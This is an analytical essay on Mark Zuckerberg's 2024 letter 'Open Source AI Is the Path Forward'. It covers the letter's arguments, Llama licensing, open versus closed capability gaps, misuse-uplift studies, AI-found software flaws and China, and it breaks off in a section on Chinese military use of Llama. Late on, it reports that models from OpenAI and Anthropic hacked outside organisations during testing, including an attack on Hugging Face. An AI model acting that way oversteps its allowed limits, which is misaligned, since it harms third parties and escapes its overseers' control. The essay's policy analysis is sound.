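# Mark Zuckerberg's "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" (July 2024): its arguments, its critics and what Meta did next

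## The letter, the Llama 3.1 release and the comparison with Linux

On July 23, 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published an open letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". On the same day, Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of three language models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Their final values are called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Meta let anyone who accepted its licence download them. Zuckerberg calls models like these "open source AI", but many of his critics insist on calling them "open-weight models".

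A customer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. The company keeps the weights, sees the text, sets the price and can change or retire the model at any time. A developer who downloads the weights of Llama 3.1 can run the model on their own machines and keep their data there. They can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or distil it (train a smaller, cheaper model on its outputs). They can also remove Meta's safety training. Meta can't see any of this or recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

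The 405B model was the reason for the fanfare. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, put its training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on 15.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is almost fifty times the computation behind the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta had released the year before. The team compared the new model with its rivals on sixteen tests. It beat GPT-4o on nine and lost on seven, mostly by a few points either way, though the losses include most of the harder tests of knowledge and reasoning. A selection, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside:

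| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge, harder version (MMLU-Pro) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 88.5 | 80.5 | 90.2 |

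Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that human judges clearly preferred GPT-4o's answers to Llama's in Meta's own side-by-side comparisons. He allowed that one could call the model "frontier if you squint"; a frontier model is one about as capable as the best in existence. Understanding AI took much the same view in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, judging the model a bit short of the leaders but by far the most powerful open-weight model up to that point.

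The release came during a fight over regulation. Time reported that California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, and the federal ENFORCE Act would limit what companies like Meta could release openly. Elon Musk, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and many venture capitalists praised the letter, and a good number of them were campaigning against such laws at the time.

After opening with Linux, Zuckerberg argues that open source AI is good for developers, Meta and the world. He says developers want to train and distil their own models, avoid dependence on one supplier, keep their data private, pay less, and invest in the long-term standard. Meta, he argues, benefits from other people's work on Llama, and the world benefits because more people have access to AI and power is less concentrated in a few companies. In discussing the benefits to the world, he also addresses safety,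 dividing harms into unintentional and intentional, and concerns about China.

### The argument from Linux

Much of the letter depends on its opening comparison with Linux. In the early days of high-performance computing, the big technology companies each built a closed version of the Unix operating system, and few people imagined that open development could produce anything as good. Linux, whose source code anyone could read and change, first gained users because it cost less and developers could modify it. Those users wrote tools, fixes and extensions, until Linux had a broader ecosystem than any closed Unix. It became the standard for cloud computing and, through Android, for most phones. Zuckerberg concludes that AI will develop in a similar way, and he places Llama at the turning point. By his account, Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models, while Llama 3 competed with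 the best. He expects Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from the following year.

The comparison with Linux depends on the ecosystem. A low price helped Linux gain its first users, but plenty of free software never beats its paid rivals. Linux pulled ahead because thousands of contributions accumulated in one shared codebase that everybody then used. The comparison holds for AI to the extent that contributions accumulate in the same way.

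### Why Meta gives the models away

Zuckerberg openly gives commercial reasons for releasing Llama. He traces his preference for open systems to Meta's experience building apps for Apple's phones, where Apple takes a commission, sets the rules and has, he says, blocked features Meta wanted to ship. He does not want to build Meta's next products on a rival's AI under similar terms. He adds that Meta does not sell access to models, so giving Llama away costs it no revenue, whereas doing the same would severely damage the business of a company like OpenAI. He also expects so much competition that any single release will give rivals only a small advantage.

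He cites as precedent the Open Compute Project, an industry group through which Meta published the designs of its servers and data centres. Suppliers standardised on those designs, which he says saved Meta billions of dollars. If chip makers and software firms tune their products for Llama, Meta's costs should fall in the same way. Meta also has a motive he doesn't state. It earns its money from advertising on social networks, which cheap AI improves, so Meta profits when the price of models drops, whoever makes them.

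John Gruber (2024), who has long written about Apple on his blog Daring Fireball, sharply criticized Zuckerberg's complaint about the company. He asked why, if Apple had blocked such valuable innovations, Meta did not ship them on Android, which is far more open. This is a fair objection to the complaint, but it does less to undermine Zuckerberg's motive, since a company can reasonably fear depending on another company's platform without being able to list the harm it has suffered.

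Mowshowitz found a tension in the business case. Zuckerberg argues that Meta can give Llama away because others will have models about as good, but also that Meta must build Llama at great expense because it would otherwise depend on others. The two claims are compatible if Llama is insurance against a market where good models are plentiful but might all come with their owners' terms. That insurance is worth buying only while the risk lasts, and if other companies release strong open-weight models, Meta can avoid dependence without building its own. The reasoning also does not commit Meta to openness. Each reason describes Meta's position in 2024, and if Meta began to sell access to its models, or came to think it had a lead worth guarding, the same reasoning would favour withholding the weights.

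### Where the comparison breaks

Programmers write Linux's source code, and they can read a line, see what it does and change it. A training program produces a language model's weights from an enormous body of text, so the nearest equivalent of source code is that program together with the text. Meta's Llama Team described the mix of text in its report (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text), but Meta released neither the text nor the means to rebuild the model from it. Someone with the weights of Llama 3.1 can adjust the finished model but cannot repeat Meta's training with changes.

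Llama also differs from Linux in how outside contributions reach later versions. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux sends a correction to the maintainers, and if they accept it, every later copy includes the fix. A developer can fine-tune a fault out of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, but this produces a separate model, and Meta starts again from data when it trains the next generation. Outside work does accumulate around the model, in software that runs it faster, chips that suit it and tools for adapting it. Zuckerberg names these when he explains what Meta hopes to get back, and he seems right on that narrower point. But much of this work is equally useful for other developers' weights, so it supports open-weight models in general more than it supports Llama.

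One partial answer is that the weights of one generation help to build the next. The Llama Team used Llama 2 to judge the quality of web pages, then trained the filters for Llama 3's data on those judgments. By releasing a much stronger model, Meta gave outsiders a better version of this tool. Mowshowitz expected people to use the 405B model mostly to train and distil other models.

Many companies share the cost of Linux, and if one of them leaves, the others carry on. Meta alone paid for Llama and decided whether there would be another version. It said that training the three Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that comes to nearly $80 million, before salaries, data or failed experiments. In this sense, a developer who chose Llama to avoid depending on OpenAI depended on Meta instead. That dependence is milder, because a downloaded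 copy keeps working whatever Meta does next, while a closed provider can switch its model off. But models are old within a year, so having a copy protects existing products better than future ones.

Gruber agreed with Zuckerberg that no company has a "moat", a lasting technical advantage that keeps competitors out, and thought closed models a poor bet for that reason. But he questioned whether AI would settle on one winner, as operating systems did. He suggested programming languages as a better comparison, because there are dozens and nearly all are open source, including those that commercial companies lead. Events have favoured his view. Nathan Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) gives a timeline of the key open-weight releases. Of the eleven entries after Llama 3.1, ten come from Chinese companies, one from OpenAI and none from Meta. Open-weight models have flourished,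 which fits Zuckerberg's general thesis, but no model has become the Linux-like standard he wanted Llama to be.

### Is Llama open source?

The complaint that Zuckerberg misuses the term "open source" matters because the freedoms the term stands for are part of why Linux spread.

Under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission to use it, which Meta may refuse. Everyone else must follow an acceptable use policy that bans plainly criminal uses, military work, the operation of critical infrastructure or transport technology, and the unlicensed practice of any profession. Anyone who distributes a product containing Llama must display "Built with Llama" and anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must begin its name with "Llama". A user who sues Meta,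 claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property, loses the licence.

Meta did loosen one important term. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison with Meta's April licence, shows that the company dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other large language models. Under the April terms, much of the distillation Zuckerberg encouraged would have breached the licence.

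The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, had disputed Meta's use of the term since Llama 2. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* it accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". After the new licence, it held in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3 licences do not give users the freedom to use the model for any purpose, and that they break the definition's rules against discriminating against persons or groups and restricting fields of endeavour. The user threshold breaks the first rule and the use policy breaks the second, while Linux's licence has neither kind of restriction.

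Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework, called the letter fascinating and influential, and conceded that people like him had probably lost the battle over the term "open source". He still told Ars Technica that Zuckerberg's use of it was "a small-scale act of cultural vandalism", a remark repeated in Xataka On's *Mark Zuckerberg Keeps Saying That His AI Model Is Open Source*. A commenter in *Case-in-Point*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, recalled Microsoft's Shared Source programme of around 2004, which mostly let outsiders look at code but not change it. The commenter wondered whether Llama might become the Windows of AI.

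Meta has a better defence than these critics acknowledge. If open source AI requires the training data, or at least a full account of it, almost no one qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI asks for. The 700-million threshold affects only a handful of very large companies, and because it applies on a single date, a start-up that later grows past it keeps its rights. Weights are also arguably the form in which people modify a model, since fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of training from scratch and few developers would retrain a 405B model even if Meta gave them everything.

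This defence supports most of what Zuckerberg promised developers. Privacy, fine-tuning and protection from a supplier's arbitrary changes all depend on having the weights and an acceptable licence, and Llama 3.1 offered both. The defence does not support the comparison with Linux, because no single company wrote Linux's rules, chose who could take part or reserved the right to end the arrangement.

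### Did open models close the gap?

Zuckerberg saw the gap between open and closed models shrinking and expected open models to take the lead. The trend supported this view at the time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, scored models from each period on a scale where the best result is 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

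Since then, the gap between open-weight and closed models has mostly stayed the same. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
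| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, 71 days before the Llama release. Raschka's series also begins that month, so Llama's true lag may have been longer. At the other end of the table, a model's lag can grow after its release. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind. Raschka also notes that closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

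Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index, having earlier put the average at three. *How far behind are open models?* used seventeen benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Public scores may understate the gap, because test questions on the open web can find their way into training data. On hacking and related skills, Alexander Barry reported a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

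The most hopeful figures for Zuckerberg come from Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology. It measured the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a person would need, and found that this doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But there is no sign of this in Epoch's or Raschka's figures, and small errors in either rate would change the date a lot. It is safer to conclude that open-weight models are keeping pace a few months behind closed ones, which is far closer than most people would have guessed in 2023.

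### Did developers switch?

Zuckerberg also predicted that the Llama 3.1 release would be an inflection point after which most developers would begin to use mainly open source models. There is less evidence on this than on capability, partly because "mainly" can mean several things. A developer might process most of their text with a cheap open model that sorts customer emails, but spend most of their budget on a closed model that writes code.

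The limited evidence so far points against Zuckerberg. Fortune (2026), reporting on Meta's return to open releases in August 2026, described an American market increasingly dominated by companies that sell closed models. Lambert, who follows open models closely and wants them to succeed, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that he and many others still pay for the most intelligent closed model. He also wrote that use of open models was heavily concentrated in a few of them. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he forecast that they would take a growing share of the market for repetitive, automated tasks.

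Price alone should have moved more people to open models. By Mozilla's count, the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. In 2024, Zuckerberg said developers could run the 405B model themselves for about half the cost of GPT-4o, but Mowshowitz relayed the objection that this held only for firms with millions of dollars in hardware, a dedicated engineering team and users around the clock. Hosting companies now remove much of that burden by running open models for a fee. Lambert argues that customers stay with closed models because the best ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". By the time an open model can do a job cheaply, the customers who pay most have moved on to a harder one. If he is right, a four-month lag is enough to keep much of the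 money with closed models, even as open ones take over more of the routine work.

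## The argument that open models are safer

Zuckerberg expects open models to be safer than closed ones, not just safe enough to release. He distinguishes unintentional harm, which an AI system causes without the people running it meaning it to, from intentional harm, which someone uses a model to cause. His argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Most worries about AI concern unintentional harm. They range from AI's influence on its billions of users to "most of the truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity".
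2. Outsiders can examine open models more widely than closed ones, and their scrutiny reduces unintentional harm, as it has in open source software.
3. A model adds to intentional harm only if it helps people do more than they could with a search engine, because it learned from information already on the internet.
4. Small bad actors who do get such help will face governments and large companies running similar models on far more computing power, and these can keep them in check.
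5. A world of open models is therefore safer than a world of closed ones.

Zuckerberg classes the science fiction scenarios, which are mostly about people losing control of AI, as unintentional harm, and so offers scrutiny as the answer to them. Mowshowitz objected that some harms are neither accidents nor attacks. If each company gives its AI agents a little more authority because its competitors do, the result can be terrible even though nobody made a mistake or meant any harm. Letting more people examine the models would not change those incentives.

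### What outsiders can learn from weights

Zuckerberg is right to claim outside scrutiny as an advantage of open models. Anyone with the weights can run the model on any input, as often as they like, without asking its developer. They can measure what happens inside it as it answers, and fine-tune it to find out whether it has abilities that its safety training hides. Another team can repeat the experiment years later on an identical copy. The developer of a closed model can refuse such access or change the model between tests.

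But outsiders can't audit weights as they audit Linux's code, because none of the 405 billion numbers is a readable rule such as "refuse to help with fraud". Researchers can trace some behaviours to patterns inside a model, but nobody can read the weights and certify what the model will never do. Outsiders learn about a model mostly by testing it, which can reveal faults but can't prove there are none. They can test closed models too, though less deeply.

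For scrutiny to make open models safer, the faults it finds also have to be fixed. When someone finds a serious fault in a released model, Meta can publish a better version, but it can't recall the copies already downloaded, and improved safety training protects only the people who leave it in place. In Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, published on the day of the release, Casey Newton wrote that Meta's rivals, by contrast, keep broad power to shut down a system that goes wrong.

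Mowshowitz added a reason why having many people inspect the code helped Linux. Linux users want their own machines to be secure, and what is safe for them is generally safe for everyone else. If something goes wrong, it mostly hurts the person running the software, and there is time to fix it and try again. But a person who runs a powerful AI model may gain from a risk that falls on others.

### The search-engine baseline

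Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine is about uplift, or how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what their existing tools allow. The comparison is sensible because a model that only repeats what is in a library adds little danger. Researchers usually measure uplift by giving some people the internet and others the internet plus a model, then comparing how they do.

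Meta ran two such studies on Llama 3. In the hacking study, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), 62 Meta employees tried to break into practice computers. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on one challenge using only the internet, then an hour on another of similar difficulty using both the internet and the 405B model. With the model, the novices completed 22% more attack phases and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

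Everyone did the unaided hour first, so some of the novices' gain may have come from practice. A benefit could also have been hidden because some volunteers ran short of time in the second hour, and some let the model finish long answers so that observers had complete output. Results varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect. Wan and colleagues also had Llama models attack a Windows machine without human help. Every attempt to exploit a flaw failed across 85 runs, though the team did not try more elaborate prompting or fine-tuning.

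For the chemical and biological study, Meta gave two-person teams six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams used only the internet. The others also had Llama 3, connected to web search, hundreds of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored each plan on criteria including scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of success. Meta found no significant improvement from using Llama 3, either across all the teams or when it analysed each model size (70B and 405B) and each type of scenario (chemical and biological) separately. It said it had checked that its sample was large enough, but it published neither the number of teams nor their scores, so outsiders can't judge how big an effect it might have missed.

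Mowshowitz doubted that tests like these would catch a dangerous model. Someone planning an attack would use a copy without safety training, perhaps fine-tuned for the purpose, so testers need such a copy too. Wan and colleagues used a version without safety training in a simulated phishing test but do not mention one in their account of the hacking study.

A newer trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested laboratory work rather than written plans. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus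 from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

The models did seem to help people get further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models got through. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

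The trial does not show that models are harmless to release. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Most important, the models date from mid-2025. They often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which later models may not do, and novices have since had more practice at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

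Models already help much more than search does with work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The two biology studies are compatible if models give people knowledge much faster than skill with equipment.

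By the summer of 2026, a developer had also found that a model could help non-experts plan an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for Amazon in which groups of non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with the help of an unreleased model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which groups had used it. The researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. The result is limited, but developers can no longer assume that a model offers nothing beyond search. Even a model trained on public information can save a person the time and judgment needed to turn scattered facts into a plan.

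The baseline can also drift if developers compare each new model with whatever people already have, because every open release then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Each model could add a little uplift and pass the test, while the total grew large. Zuckerberg's choice of a search engine as the baseline avoids this problem, provided that developers keep that baseline after stronger open models have spread.

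### Can larger defenders keep attackers in check?

If a model does help attackers, Zuckerberg relies on the balance-of-power argument that wide access to similar models is safe because larger, better-resourced defenders can check bad actors. He gives Meta's social networks as an example, since Meta uses AI at scale to find and remove harmful activity. The argument has some merit, because a defender who can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model has an advantage over the attacker.

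Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson from the example. He argued that Meta holds off spammers and fraudsters partly because its tools are better than theirs, and that releasing the best model gives that advantage away. He also saw no reason to assume that extra computing power would decide every contest, and Zuckerberg gives none.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told Time that attackers need to get lucky only once, while defenders need luck every time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 independent attempts at a catastrophic attack has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. To reduce that to 1%, defenders would have to cut the chance of success per attempt a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000.

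Real attempts are not independent, because defenders learn from failed attacks and attackers copy successful ones. The calculation also matters only where a single success is intolerable, and a bank can survive many frauds. Even so, an open release can raise both the number of people able to try and each person's chance of success, and Zuckerberg would need to show that defenders with more computers outweigh both effects.

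Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Time that not all the large actors are benevolent and that he expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to hold on to power. Chaudhry, who is originally from Pakistan, added that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are much more dangerous for countries with new institutions and little money. Well-equipped companies in California can protect poorly funded hospitals elsewhere only if someone pays for the help to reach them.

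Mowshowitz put the chance that Llama 3.1 itself was safe enough for all practical purposes above 99%. Leaving aside its effect on America's position against rival states, he thought the release was good for the world. But he was dismayed by the principle behind it. He thought that if Meta kept releasing ever more capable models, one of them would eventually be able to contribute to a catastrophe. Meta's tests might well miss this, and it could not take the model back. He would have welcomed the same release from a company that accepted that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly.

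### Software can be patched, people can't

The balance-of-power argument is strongest in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same tools as attackers. A company can run a model on its own code, fix the flaws it finds before anyone attacks, and send the fix to every customer at almost no cost. Defenders have no equivalent in biology. As Miotti pointed out, a virus can spread and kill in days, while getting a treatment to people can take years. More computing power might shorten the search for a vaccine, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time.

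Events in 2026 tested the cybersecurity case. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the organisations that number software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

Repairs have been slower. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected companies and open source developers access to Mythos, a powerful closed model, to look for flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's analysis of the results. By November 2, the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports left 5,276. Anthropic had reported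 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers, another 193 were waiting to be sent, and 217 were marked as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries and 15 fixes.

The work is limited by how many possible flaws people can check. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Sending out unchecked reports leaves the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic, and Poireault wrote that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

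The ledger overstates the shortfall. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, noted that it covers only open source projects, so it omits any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Attackers have also used very few of the flaws so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. An earlier VulnCheck study, the subject of *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*, found that attackers had exploited about 1.3% of AI-found flaws in general.

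The increase in discovered flaws has not produced a matching increase in attacks. This supports Zuckerberg's general optimism about cybersecurity, though if the number of discovered flaws doubled and the share exploited stayed the same, twice as many would be exploited. It is weaker support for equal access, because Glasswing gives defenders a better model than the public has, which is the advantage Mowshowitz wanted to keep. Alexander Barry estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on hacking skills, about as long as Glasswing had been running in November. If maintainers can't clear their backlog in that time, attackers with an open model could find many of the same flaws still unfixed.

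### The argument in 2026

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 10, 2026 about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). In 2024 he had presented the balance of power as the answer to deliberate misuse, and he now extended that argument to nearly every risk from AI, including loss of control.

He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligence skilled at cybersecurity and could use it to break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, systems would become more secure than they are today, because all those copies would help to harden them. The thought experiment compares two extremes and leaves out the arrangement that Glasswing represents, in which defenders get the model before everyone else. It also assumes that the hardening is already done, while the backlog of 2026 is a problem that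 arises during the hardening.

Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg moves closer to his critics on this point. In 2024 his argument relied on defenders having similar models and more computing power. He now says they will sometimes have more advanced models too. He also proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the models are released. Giving defenders a head start makes the argument more convincing, but it does so by making access less equal.

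He calls for "additional humility" about biology, because history offers few precedents. He says bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wants governments to control physical materials and approve new treatments faster. The laboratory trial gives some support to this emphasis on materials and physical work. If harmful examples begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". A company can do that with a model on its own servers, but once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, it can apply the adjustment only to its next model.

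Zuckerberg says the greatest danger to human control of AI would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. One lab could then have a far stronger model than anyone else, and outsiders would know little about it. But he also describes a danger that doesn't depend on secrecy. An AI that improves itself could become so efficient that it commanded more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. Defenders could then fall behind even if they had more hardware. He proposes that companies devote most of their computing power to goals that people set, which depends on those companies keeping their word while they compete.

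He also redefines alignment, the work of making AI systems act as intended, to mean that an agent shares its user's goals and values instead of its maker's, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Many different agents would then check one another, as people and businesses do. This definition answers a fair complaint about models that impose their makers' opinions. But it makes intentional harm harder to prevent, because an agent that serves a malicious user counts as aligned, and that user can remove the boundaries from an open-weight model.

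Newton replied in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, where he disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He accused Zuckerberg of turning safety into a question about who holds power, when developers still struggle to control the systems they build. He pointed to recent cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations during tests. He added that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Of all the replies, this one most damages the case for open weights, because nobody can recall released weights after they contribute to an irreversible harm.

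Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also cited the hacking incidents, at least one of which involved a Meta model. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote him asking how Meta or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He wants governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development. His objection applies to closed labs as much as open ones. In one of the incidents, an OpenAI model that the company was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Keeping the model's weights private did not prevent the attack, and by Zuckerberg's account, Hugging Face used open models to help repair the damage.

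## The argument about China

Zuckerberg's answer to deliberate misuse depends on defenders having more computing power than attackers, so it does not cover a rival state with its own large data centres. In 2024 some people argued that American companies should keep their weights private so that China could not have them, and Zuckerberg answers them with a separate argument in the letter.

Zuckerberg argues that closing American models would not keep them from China. He writes that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to make stealing them hard. In a passage that Time quoted, he says that closing the models would leave the leading ones to a few big companies "plus our geopolitical adversaries", while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out. He adds that America's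 strength is open, decentralised innovation, so confining its developers to closed models makes it more likely that the country won't lead at all.

The argument needs two things to be true: that China would get closed models anyway, and that openness helps America stay ahead.

### Would China get the models anyway?

Zuckerberg is right about the size of the models. In the format Meta used for training, the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up 2 bytes each, or 810 GB. Developers often compress each parameter to 4 bits, which reduces the total to about 200 GB with some loss of quality. Either version fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. A thief with access to the company's network could also copy the full 810 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two hours.

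Models have grown since then. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, which would still fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

But a small file can still be hard to steal. The thief has to reach the machines that hold it and get it out before anyone notices, and a company can make both harder. If it capped data leaving those machines at one megabyte per second, for instance, copying the full 810 GB would take more than nine days. Zuckerberg treats weak security as a fixed fact about technology companies, but it depends partly on how much they are willing to spend and how much inconvenience they will accept. Perhaps no company can hold off a determined state forever.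 That makes some thefts likely, but it doesn't mean that every model is already lost.

Andrea Miotti of Control AI made the bluntest objection. He told Time that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". His objection leaves out everyone else who gains from a release, but theft and release do have quite different effects. A theft takes time and may fail, and if it succeeds, it gives the weights to one intelligence service, which has reasons to keep them secret. A release gives them to every company and laboratory in China on the first day. In the essay that Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg himself wrote that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If so, a theft that takes two months is much better for America than an immediate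 release.

Distillation gives Zuckerberg a stronger case than espionage does. A rival that pays for access to a closed model can distil it without having the weights. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused China of taking American labs' intellectual property in this way on an "industrial scale". Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, described how Anthropic reported similar attempts against its Claude models in October and then stopped users from altering the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. A company that sells the public access to a model therefore can't keep all the model's abilities private. It can make copying slower and less complete, but only if it hasn't published the weights.

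Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the best case for release, one that doesn't depend on theft, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). He expected a global open standard for AI to emerge, as Linux and Android had, whether or not the United States took part. The standard would become embedded in the world's infrastructure, manufacturing and finance, so he argued that it should be American. On this view, some Chinese use of Llama is acceptable if the rest of the world builds on it. But developers can replace a model's weights far more easily than an operating system, so America would have to keep releasing the best open models rather than just the first ones.

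### Llama in Chinese military research

On November 1, 2024, Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), which described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The Reuters report calls the base model Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first Llama, and SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) names the earlier model. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state aviation company with military ties described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming from aircraft. A third paper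 covered Llama's use in policing.

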